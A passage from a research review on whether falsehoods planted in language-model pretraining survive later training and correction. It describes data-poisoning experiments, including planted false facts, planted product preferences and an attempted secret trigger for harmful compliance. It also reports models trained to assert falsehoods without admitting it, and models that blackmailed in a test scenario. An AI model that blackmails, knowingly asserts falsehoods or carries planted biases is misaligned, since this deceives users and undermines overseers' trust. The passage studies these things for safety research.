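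It is less clear that the models learned the new events. In the three models that improved most on true-or-false questions, accuracy rose more for events before the cutoff than after it. The team also wrote questions from pages published after the last of the new training text. Five of the six models improved on those too, by an average of 0.028 on the combined score, compared with 0.043 on the ordinary newer questions. The models almost certainly had not read the answers to the later questions, so part of the gain probably comes from something else, such as better guesses or familiarity with recent topics. The team also reported each model's results at the learning rate that worked best for it, which tends to inflate the gains. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of learning, because five of the six models gained more on newer questions than on older ones. A control trained on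 an equal amount of older text would help separate these explanations.

Many answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. After the new training, OLMo 2 7B switched from wrong to right on 26.0% of all the older true-or-false questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons, each extra correct answer gained went with about 0.6 lost. A model that guesses will change some answers in both directions anyway, so not every change means that it gained or lost a fact.

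Repeated pages may explain why older knowledge survived so well. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new, so much of the "newer" text probably repeated what the models had already seen. A recrawled page that once contained a falsehood repeats it unless the page's owner has since corrected it.

The experiment didn't separately score facts whose answers had changed. Most questions about recent events require a model to learn something new, and there may be no old answer to replace. A successful update could even count as a loss. If a model starts naming the current head of a government when asked about an earlier one, its answer goes from right to wrong.

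### Replaced, or filed under a date

Zhao and Zhu tested changed facts more directly. They took 5,324 real facts whose answers had changed between 2001 and 2023 and continued the pretraining of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. In their data, for example, the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur is Mauricio Pochettino from 2014 to 2019, José Mourinho in 2020 and Antonio Conte from 2021 to 2023. The training text combined three parts:

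- questions without a year, with the answers from 2016 to 2023 in chronological order (52 million tokens)
- questions with a year, covering 2001 to 2023 in random order (35 million tokens)
- ordinary web text (53 million tokens)

Accuracy on the latest answer rose from 42% to 98% when a question gave no year, and accuracy on questions that gave a past year rose from 40% to 99%. The model had therefore learned to give the latest answer by default, but it could still give an older one when the prompt included the year. However, the training text had taught it to do this by pairing each old answer with its year, which ordinary newer web pages would do less consistently.

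The model did worse on other changing facts from the same dataset, which the dated questions had left out. It lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right. The drop was similar when Zhao and Zhu shuffled all the training text, so chronological order did not cause it. General damage to the model's knowledge also seems an unlikely cause, because accuracy on a separate set of facts only fell from 89.0% to 88.9%. Perhaps training on recent answers made the model favor newer answers to similar questions, even when the question included a year. Zhao and Zhu don't report what the model answered instead, so the old answers may have become harder to retrieve or disappeared.

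The order of the late text can determine which answer a model gives by default. Zhao and Zhu tested this on a small model that had learned shuffled biographies of invented people, half of them undated. They trained it again on records it had already seen, with the recent undated ones in chronological order. Accuracy on undated questions about the latest value rose from 25% to 93%, while accuracy on dated questions stayed at 98%. With the same records in random order, accuracy on undated questions was 22%. A late phase that shuffles old and new pages together may therefore fail to make the newest answer the default, even if it contains that answer.

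The update method also affects older answers. Zhao and Zhu used four knowledge-editing methods to change the latest value of facts about invented people, then asked about the same people in earlier years. ROME changed more than 80% of the answers about those years, often replacing the old answer even for years when it was true. The other three methods, including MEMIT, changed between 14.5% and 24.7%.

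A planted falsehood isn't tied to particular years, but a model could associate it with a kind of text. If the false answer, Berlin, appeared mostly in forum posts and the correct answer, Paris, in curated encyclopedia articles, the model could learn to give each answer in the style of text where it appeared. Annealing on the articles might then strengthen Paris mainly in prompts that resemble an encyclopedia, and leave Berlin as the likelier answer in casual conversation.

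## What instruction tuning and preference training do to false beliefs from pretraining

Post-training follows annealing and consists of supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning), preference training and often reinforcement learning. Usually none of the post-training examples are about a given falsehood, though less often some of them contradict it. If a falsehood survives post-training that included no examples about it, this doesn't show that correction fails.

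### When post-training never mentions the falsehood

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to track falsehoods planted in pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had manipulated. In the experiment on beliefs, they planted conversations in which an assistant always gave the same answer to a given comparison. Fifty comparisons were factual, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, and the planted answer was always wrong. Another 50 were between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers. They generated 50 wordings of the question for each comparison, trained on 40 and kept 10 for testing.

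The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on general conversations and on examples of safe, helpful replies, followed by preference training on the same datasets. On the held-out questions, the team checked whether a response with the planted answer was more probable than one with the alternative. This was true more often for the manipulated models than for clean models, for both facts and products, and the difference remained after preference training. The difference was at most about 25 percentage points, so on most questions the false text did not change which response was more probable. In one case where it did, a fully post-trained 7-billion-weight model was asked whether Texas is larger than California. It answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave made-up areas for both states.

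The models were trained on a large amount of manipulated text. If the team divided it evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, roughly the amount at which Slocum and colleagues' models began to accept a false claim. Because the post-training data were general, the experiment tests something close to background replay, not correction.

It also can't show how much of the bias post-training removed, because Zhang and colleagues measured the bias only after supervised fine-tuning. Another of their experiments shows why an earlier measurement matters. They tried to plant a secret phrase that would make the model comply with harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect on the finished models' safety. They first concluded that safety training had overwritten the behavior, but later explained that the model had never reliably learned it.

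*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with a closer control. The team trained one copy of the base model Qwen3-14B on web text mixed with synthetic documents that treat invented entities as real. For a second copy, they replaced each synthetic document with web text of the same length. They then trained both copies on 200,000 general examples of chat, science and software engineering. When asked whether the invented entities were real or fictional, the first copy assigned about 95% probability to "real", and the second assigned 53%.

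This belief may be unusually easy to preserve, because the model had learned nothing about these entities that contradicted it. The post-training was also much shorter than a commercial developer's and included no reinforcement learning. But the result is consistent with Banaei and colleagues, who found that most of a document's effect survived OLMo 2's official post-training.

Trained behavior seems less durable than trained beliefs. Nutter and colleagues also examined a 120-billion-parameter model that another team had midtrained on documents describing good values. Before supervised fine-tuning, it never blackmailed anyone in a test scenario, while a control trained without those documents did so 19% of the time. After fine-tuning, the rates rose to 31.5% for the model and 37% for the control. Instruction data directly train how a model responds to people, so they probably affect its behavior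 more than its beliefs about facts the data never mention.

### What a preference pair changes

When supervised fine-tuning includes a corrected answer, it uses the same next-word loss as pretraining, so the earlier calculation for a single training step still applies. Preference training uses a different loss. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, each example has a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the loss as

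m = log [π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)] − log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

L = −log σ(βm)

Here π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from just before preference training. The function σ(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close π stays to π_ref.

If y_w gives the true answer and y_l the injected one, the first term is the margin between them, and m is how much that margin has grown since preference training began. The loss therefore falls as soon as the model moves towards the true answer, even if it still prefers the injected one. In the earlier example, training on the falsehood left a margin of −1.4 between Paris and Berlin, so the model prefers Paris only once m exceeds 1.4.

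DPO also treats the false answer differently from next-word training. Suppose both responses are single tokens and training can adjust each logit freely. Each step then raises the true answer's logit and lowers the false answer's by the same amount:

ηβ(1 − σ(βm))

In next-word training, by contrast, the push nearly stops once the false answer becomes unlikely. In the earlier worked example, this happened within ten steps, when the margin had grown by 5.9. With β = 0.1, the DPO push would still have 71% of its initial strength at that point. DPO can therefore push a false answer much further down in principle, but very low learning rates, such as the one used for Olmo 3, limit how far it goes.

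Real responses are longer than one token, so the loss can fall in other ways. If the true response is also the more polite one, training can widen the gap by making polite wording more probable. The loss can also fall when both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one falls further. When the people or models comparing responses choose the false one, DPO strengthens the falsehood. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of an annotator who might prefer a confident answer that Australia's capital is Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the bare word "Canberra".

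### Training for factual accuracy

To address this, Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each response in a public preference dataset as factual or not. They added synthetic false responses, for a total of 45,000 pairs. Whenever the preferred response was false and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. For pairs in which only the rejected response was false, they also subtracted 100 from the margin m in the loss. If β is 0.1, this makes the push to widen the margin about twice as strong at the start and keeps that push from fading as the margin grows.

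They compared this method with ordinary DPO on seven instruction-tuned models. The table shows the share of responses to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
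| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less accurate. Swapping the mislabeled pairs improved on ordinary DPO in all five models where the team tested this change separately, which suggests that the original preferences had often rewarded false responses. The model trained with the full method was more accurate than the original in every case except Gemma-2-2B. These scores probably overstate the method's benefit, because the same model labeled the training data and judged the results.

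TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, avoids that problem because it has its own answer key. Its questions are also closer to the falsehoods a model absorbs from the web. On questions with one correct option, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before further training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after factuality-aware DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on accurate responses lowered the score to 39.3%, so true examples on other subjects did not correct the misconceptions.

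The preference pairs probably did not teach the model the answers to questions they did not cover. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that their method helps larger models more because those models have more knowledge to draw out. On that reading, the model had already learned both the misconception and the truth, and training changed which one it tended to choose. That would be suppression, although the model might also have learned to avoid options that sound like myths. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to plant a falsehood, contradict it in the preference pairs, and compare the model with a matched control trained without the falsehood, both on related questions and after further training.

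### The cost of teaching facts through fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model the true answer, but it may make the model's answers about other facts worse. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on facts they could not previously recall began to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly before. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They counted a fact as known if the model answered a question about it correctly in all 20 runs, each with different example questions in the prompt, and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other known facts.

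| Weights trained | Training facts | Accuracy on the unknown facts | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known and unknown | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward (MLP) layers only | Known and unknown | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | Known and unknown | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All | Known only | — | 95.8% |

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. The run with only known facts had no such decline, so the drop was caused by the unknown facts rather than by fine-tuning itself.

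A question that the model always answers with the same falsehood counts as unknown under this scheme, because the model never gives the right answer. A large batch of corrections might therefore damage the model's knowledge of other facts in the same way. If developers train only the attention layers to prevent this, the model will probably not learn the corrections.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the damage depends on how closely the new names resemble the old. They taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", reduced accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, while random identifiers reduced it by only 2.1. With a million places, the losses were 39 points and at most 4. They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which training on a new fact j shifts the score of answer y for an old subject h by

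η ⟨u_y, u_j − ū⟩ · ρ_jh

Here u_y is the output vector for answer y, u_j is the output vector for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The overlap ρ_jh between the two subjects' internal representations determines which old facts the update disturbs. A correction about one real city should therefore disturb answers about other cities more than answers about chemistry.

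Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing knowledge before it adds much new knowledge. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) pretrained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its recall of the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Before fine-tuning, the model already made confident wrong guesses about people it had never seen, and it took many steps to unlearn those guesses.

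Corrections may do less harm than this, because they usually concern subjects the model has already seen. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned another model on people who rarely appeared in pretraining, there was no rapid collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. But the new text agreed with what the model had read before. Neither team tested conflicting answers about familiar subjects, which are what corrections usually provide.

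Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting of other known facts from about 15 points to 2 with self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of a frozen copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many of the new facts. For a correction, however, the penalty would partly preserve the falsehood. Suppose the frozen copy gives the false answer a probability of 0.95 and the true one 0.05. With the team's settings, the combined loss on that example is lowest when the new model gives the false answer about 0.37 and the true one about 0.63. The new model would favor the true answer to a direct question, but the false one would remain fairly likely.

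Ordinary instruction tuning does less damage. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its accuracy on a set of known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. They caution that some of the lost answers may reflect weaker recall rather than lost knowledge.

### Whether post-training only hides earlier learning

A common view is that post-training changes how a model answers but leaves what it learned in pretraining in place. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested part of this view by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. They had a model judge a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", while they replaced its internal state at one position and layer with the state from a matching true statement. If the judgment moved towards "true", that position and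 layer helped to carry the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of these effects from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones also changed little.

Du and colleagues copied internal states between a base model and its post-trained version. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones. The idea that post-training adds a thin layer over an unchanged model does not explain this. Their experiments used ordinary facts that post-training had no reason to reverse, so they provide little evidence about falsehoods that post-training contradicts. Du and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues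 in which DPO made a model less toxic by training it to bypass the components that promote toxic text, without removing them.

Nutter and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that post-training does not change factual beliefs. They trained five false claims into a base Qwen3-14B, then added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained version. That version's belief in the claims rose from 9.8 to 82 on a 100-point scale, so post-training's changes apparently did not interfere with the falsehoods. But the post-training had been done on a model without the falsehoods, so the experiment does not test whether post-training corrects falsehoods a model already believes.

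The best evidence that a model's trained answers can differ from its internal assessment again comes from teaching falsehoods. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on responses from a model that had been instructed to assert a false fact and never admit that it was false. The training data left out the instruction. A linear probe, trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, then scored true and false statements about the fact. The more strongly the probe still scored the true statements above the false ones, the more the model misbehaved in general. This is a correlation across facts, and a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use in its answers. Still, the result suggests that training on responses can change what a model asserts faster than it changes the model's internal assessment.

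Other late training changes more than a model's answers to direct questions. Slocum and colleagues trained false claims into an instruction-tuned model, and the claims mostly withstood direct challenges. The researchers conclude that their training did more than create a "trigger reflex" that direct questions activate. Zucchet and colleagues found that learning new people left attention patterns almost unchanged, and they reproduced the collapse in recall in a tiny network with no attention layers. They attribute the collapse to corrupted associations in the feed-forward layers, which would mean that the training damaged the stored facts and not just the model's ability to retrieve them.

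How thoroughly a correction takes effect therefore probably depends more on the training text and the size of the weight changes than on whether the correction comes before or after instruction tuning. A few preference pairs at a very low learning rate seem likely to suppress a falsehood at most, while long training on varied documents might do more. Researchers could help test this by using the probe from *Knowingly Wrong* after preference training that contradicts a planted falsehood, to see whether the model's internal activity still favors the falsehood when its answers no longer do.

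## Whether a corrected answer carries over to rewordings, inferences and decisions

A correction usually states a fact in a few simple forms, such as "The capital of France is Paris". Many tasks depend on the fact indirectly, such as working out which city a new French minister will have to move to. In the most direct test of whether performance on such tasks recovers along with the answer, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, trained them on the true ones, and then had them play a guessing game that depends on knowing capitals.

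### A game that turns answers into a decision

The game, Guess the Capital, uses eight city cards: a country's true capital, the injected one and six others. A simple program tries to pick the capital by choosing the card that best fits a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. The model answers from memory, without seeing the cards. The program always uses the same rule, so two models can produce different picks from the same cards only by answering differently. The training text never mentions the game.

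An invented board for France, built with the same kind of code, could contain Paris, Berlin, Rome, Cairo, Lima, Oslo, Tokyo and Madrid:

| Question | Cities in the group | Answer if the capital is Paris | Answer if it is Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris, Rome, Lima, Tokyo | Yes | No |
| 2 | Berlin, Rome, Oslo, Tokyo | No | Yes |
| 3 | Paris, Berlin, Lima, Oslo | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Cairo, Lima, Oslo, Tokyo | No | No |
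| 5 | Paris, Rome, Cairo, Oslo | Yes | No |
| 6 | Berlin, Rome, Cairo, Lima | No | Yes |
| 7 | Paris, Berlin, Cairo, Tokyo | Yes | Yes |

Madrid is in none of the groups, so seven "no" answers indicate Madrid. Any two cities have different answers to exactly four questions. For Paris and Berlin, these are questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each of the other three questions has the same right answer whichever of the two is the capital.

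The program counts how many of the model's answers disagree with each card's pattern and picks the card with the fewest. If a model gives the answers for Paris but gets question 4 wrong, Paris has one disagreement and every other card has at least three, so the program still picks it. Inconsistent answers can make the program pick a city that has nothing to do with the falsehood. For example, if the model answers "yes" to questions 1, 2, 5 and 6, two answers fit Paris and two fit Berlin. Paris, Berlin and Rome then tie with two disagreements each, and the program uses the confidence of the answers to break the tie. If the model also wrongly answers "no" to question 3, Rome has the fewest disagreements and the program picks it.

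The model doesn't write its answers. For each group S, Tian and Rizoiu compute ℓ(S), the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" when the question names the cities in S. They do the same for S′, the other four cities, and combine the two scores:

p = σ(½[ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′)])

The answer counts as "yes" if p is at least 0.5. The subtraction cancels any general preference for the word "true", and the fixed options rule out the malformed replies that spoiled other decision tests.

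Without any correction, training on false statements changed direct answers far more than it changed decisions. The table gives results for four of the eight models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on 1,000 false statements per country, and for their matched clean controls.

| Model | Direct probes favoring the injected capital | Injected card, clean | Injected card, false | Right card, clean | Right card, false |
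|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |

The first column of percentages covers only the falsely trained models. Llama, for example, almost always preferred the injected capital when asked directly, but its answers in the game led to the right card on 88.4% of boards. The training text for the smaller Qwen models also included 465 true statements about each of these countries, which may have protected their decisions. But few decisions moved to the injected card when Tian and Rizoiu removed the true statements, in one run per model. At least in these two models, decisions apparently still relied on what the model had learned in pretraining.

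Where results in the game did change, the errors looked like those a false belief would cause. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy on questions with different answers for the two capitals was 68.7% after truthful training and 54.7% after false training. On questions with the same answer for both, accuracy was 73.1% after truthful training and slightly higher, at 76.2%, after false training.

### What replay and correction did

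Tian and Rizoiu first tried background replay. They took three Qwen2.5-1.5B models already trained on false statements alongside true ones, and trained them for 2,048 updates on geography text that left out the affected countries. The number of responses beginning with the injected city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, and it rose in every run.

Replay also failed to correct the falsehood in larger models. After training on fresh background text, a Llama model still asserted the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences, and a Gemma model did so in all 12. When trained on the true statements instead, each model produced 12 true sentences. Neither corrected model returned to an injected answer on 48 factual probes, even after training on another 512,000 tokens of unrelated text.

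In the main correction experiment, falsehoods had replaced the true statements. The false capitals formed a cycle, so each city was the false capital of one country and the true capital of another. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times, with a different set of 11 countries each time, and trained clean controls in parallel. They then trained every model for 2,048 updates (about 2.1 million tokens) of either correction or replay.

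After correction, the falsely trained models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, they found the right card on 10.8% of boards, compared with 12.5% expected from random picks. The clean controls, given the same correction, found it on 88.4%.

Tian and Rizoiu then apply the formula from the first section to game accuracy. They subtract the falsely trained model's accuracy after replay from its accuracy after correction, then subtract the same difference for the clean control. The result, Δ, was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points in the three runs.

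Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. However, most of those decisions were still right before the correction, when the same falsely trained models found the right card on 81.1% to 93.5% of boards. Training on the true statements then ruined them.

The middle run suggests that text other than the true statements could also do this. The corrected models scored between 6.5% and 17.1%, and their clean controls between 82.9% and 94.5%. Since Δ was only −27.3 points in the middle run, the falsely trained model must also have been at least 38 points behind its clean control after replay. False training may have left these models fragile, so that several kinds of further training could break the skill the game requires.

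### Lost skill or returning belief

The program picked the injected capital on 25 of 825 boards, or 3%, well below the 12.5% expected by chance. It would often have picked that capital if the correction had only suppressed the falsehood and the game had brought it back. On 696 boards, the program picked the wrong card even though the model preferred the true capital in all five wordings of the direct question.

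The separate answers help to narrow down what went wrong. The corrected models answered 39.1% of same-side questions correctly, against 86.1% for the corrected clean models. Tian and Rizoiu's other totals imply an accuracy of about 59% on the questions that separate the two capitals. Different explanations predict different combinations:

| How the model answers | Same-side questions right | Separating questions right | Card the program picks |
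|---|---|---|---|
| As if Paris were the capital | 100% | 100% | Paris |
| As if Berlin were the capital | 100% | 0% | Berlin |
| Accepts both equally | 100% | About 50% | Mostly Paris or Berlin |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | Any card |
| Rejects any group that includes Berlin | 0% | 100% | Any card except Berlin |
| Corrected models | 39.1% | About 59% | True 10.8%, injected 3.0%, other 86.2% |

The results are closest to what guessing would produce, which suggests damaged competence rather than a returning belief. They also somewhat resemble the results of a model that rejects groups containing the injected city. A weak tendency to do this, combined with a lot of guessing, would explain why the same-side answers were worse than chance and why the injected card was so rare. Tian and Rizoiu did not test this, but could do so by comparing "yes" answers for groups with and without the injected city.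 If the tendency is real, the falsehood still affects the model's decisions, but pushes them away from Berlin.

Models kept most of their accuracy on decisions when their training data had included true statements alongside the false ones. After correction, these models preferred the truth in 98.8% of direct comparisons, and their game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The values of Δ ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points. The two experiments also used different numerical precision and partly different countries, so keeping the true statements may not be the only reason for the better result.

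The correction had not overwritten the falsehood even in these models, which still differed from clean models that had never learned it. Their median margin in favor of the true capital was between 4.5 and 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for the clean models after the same correction. When Tian and Rizoiu told them to use the injected capital, their answers led to it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models.

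One of these corrected models seems to have kept the skill. Putting the true capital in the prompt raised its score from 43 to 55 out of 55 boards, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. The model could use the fact when it was in the prompt but was less reliable when it had to recall it. Tian and Rizoiu did not run this check on the models whose game play had collapsed, where it would have been most informative.

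The evidence for the collapse comes from one small model and three runs. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test nine combinations of a model and a type of fact, including atomic numbers and US postal abbreviations. In six, the clean controls, which were trained only on true statements, already played the game too poorly to continue. Of the remaining three, only Qwen with capitals had clean controls that stayed competent throughout. Llama's all fell below the required 80% after correction. The corrections were also a narrow set of short sentences, and a similar number of true statements spread through ordinary pretraining text might do less damage.

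### Questions that need a second step

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested whether a new answer carries over to questions that use it as an intermediate step. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on one changed fact at a time, such as a person's country of citizenship. The models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. When asked for the head of state of that person's country, without writing out their reasoning, they were right about 30% of the time. They were right 51% to 54% of the time on equivalent questions about facts from pretraining.

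Shi traced the failure to where the new fact sits in the network. To find the head of state, the model first has to turn "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" into an internal representation of a country, such as Japan, which it uses from the middle layers onwards. Fine-tuning mostly taught the model to produce the word "Japan" in the layers near the output. At the last layer where Qwen2.5-7B uses the country representation, the internal state was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the training.

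Shi then replaced that state with the one the original model has after reading the new country's name in a neutral sentence. The success rate on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the training method. The second step had been working all along, but it had been using the old country.

Adding a term to the training loss had a similar effect:

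‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the trained model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state after reading "Japan". Minimizing this distance, along with a second term that protects facts about other people, raised the success rate to between 62% and 71%. The method requires a list of the facts to change, so it does not help with errors nobody has identified.

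In Shi's experiment the new facts were false and the old ones true, but the same mechanism could equally affect the correction of a misconception from pretraining. The model might give the right answer when asked directly and still use the misconception in its second step. When researchers instead implant a falsehood by brief fine-tuning, the second step may still use the older, true fact, which would help to explain why false capitals so rarely showed up in the game.

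In an example that fits this account, Tian and Rizoiu taught Qwen2.5-1.5B that Chile's capital is Berlin, then asked for the currency of Chile's capital. The model answered "Chilean peso" when asked for only the currency, but "Berlin" and "Euro" when told to name the capital first. Across 231 questions to three falsely trained models, the models gave the false capital's currency or continent 63 times when told to name the capital first, and once when asked for only the answer. The short answers don't prove that the models used Santiago as the intermediate step, because a model can also connect Chile to the peso without identifying the capital. Writing out the intermediate step should help a correction take effect, just as it helped the falsehood.

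A model can fail to draw inferences from a newly learned fact even when it has no old answer to overwrite. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models biomedical and academic facts that were almost all new to them. Recall was between 97.4% and 99.8%, but accuracy on questions that chained two of the new facts was between 4.6% and 18.2%. Accuracy was between 77.4% and 98.2% on questions that asked what two facts had in common, where the answer was a word the models had already learned to give.

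Copying the model's own internal state from one layer to another raised accuracy on the chained questions to between 18% and 54%. Dai and colleagues chose the most effective layers, so these figures are upper limits. Still, the results suggest that the facts were in the network but not where the reasoning could use them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) traces the problem to pretraining. It reports that models with near-perfect recall of single facts performed at chance on two- and three-step questions about people who had never appeared in such combinations during pretraining.

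Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, used more realistic text. They invented changes to 1,000 real people, companies, festivals and other subjects, wrote five news articles about each, and mixed these with real news for continued pretraining. In one invented change, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gave up all private sponsorship. When asked an indirect question, which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, a model listed the festival. Across 60 such questions, two updated models gave answers reflecting the old fact 78% to 85% of the time and the new one 0.3% to 3.0% of the time.

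The small figure makes the result look worse than it is. An answer that doesn't mention the festival counts as reflecting neither fact, even though it may be correct, and 15% to 22% of answers were counted this way. The questions were also hard, since a model given the right articles in its prompt still used the old fact in a quarter of its answers.

Models can also fail to apply revised medical guidelines that are in the prompt. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave models both the old and revised recommendations. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9% into its own recommendations. A corrected model that fails on a difficult question may therefore have learned the new fact, so a fair test also needs to measure how well the model answers when the fact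 is in the prompt.

Training on examples of reasoning may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents new facts in stories and trains the model on questions that use those facts as intermediate steps. It reports large improvements for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B. When Shi tried a version of this training on smaller models, success on questions with a changed intermediate step rose only from 30% to between 34% and 38%. The difference could be due to model size or to the choice of questions, because the final answer in many benchmark questions is the newly trained word, which fine-tuning already teaches well.

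### Rewordings, reversals and yes-or-no questions

Simple rewording is less of a problem. In the collapsed Qwen models, the correction held in almost every wording of the direct question that Tian and Rizoiu tried. Nguyen and colleagues found outdated answers to fewer than 10% of paraphrased questions after one update. Models have more trouble when asked to confirm or reject a statement.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, then continued training them with a new answer in every sentence. The models switched to the new answer when asked for the cure. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still tended to say yes, and they also said yes to the new one. Davidson and colleagues point out that the second round of training included no statement that the old answer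 was wrong. Training on "The capital of France is Paris" likewise doesn't directly teach a model to answer "no" when asked whether the capital is Berlin.

This can't explain the collapse in the game, though it could matter there, since the game also consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that accepted both capitals would still answer the same-side questions correctly, but the corrected models got most of those wrong. Tian and Rizoiu's scoring also compares each group with the remaining four cities, so a model with even a slight preference for Paris over Berlin would find the right card.

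Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using weekly music charts. When judging which song held a given chart position, models from OpenAI and Google had more trouble rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than rejecting another song from the top ten. Neighboring weeks are easy to confuse, so this is weaker evidence than the training experiment.

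A fact can also fail to carry over when the question runs in the opposite direction. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, which researchers call the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. When models only had to recognize the right answer among several options, reversed questions were no harder. The models therefore seem to have trouble recalling the reversed connection rather than lacking it completely.

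A correction may change a fact in one direction but not in reverse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that even in models whose training had fixed the reversal curse, the two directions had very different internal representations, as if the models had stored two separate facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) studied models trained from scratch on networks of related facts, and reports that editing a fact also changed its reverse in models that had developed a particular internal structure. In models without that structure, edits left contradictions.

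Training on a falsehood can also change some kinds of answers and not others. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu removed the true statements and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on the answers. The model then gave the false capital on all 55 direct prompts, including 11 that stated the true capital. But when given a city and asked for its country, it was right in 10 of 11 cases, and it rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. These reversed and yes-or-no answers needed almost no correction, so an experimenter who wants to test a correction on such questions first has to check that the falsehood affected them.

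### A false number and a false story

Unlike a single city name, much misinformation combines several claims. Tian and Rizoiu studied a real example from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The posts got both the number and the offense wrong. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires.

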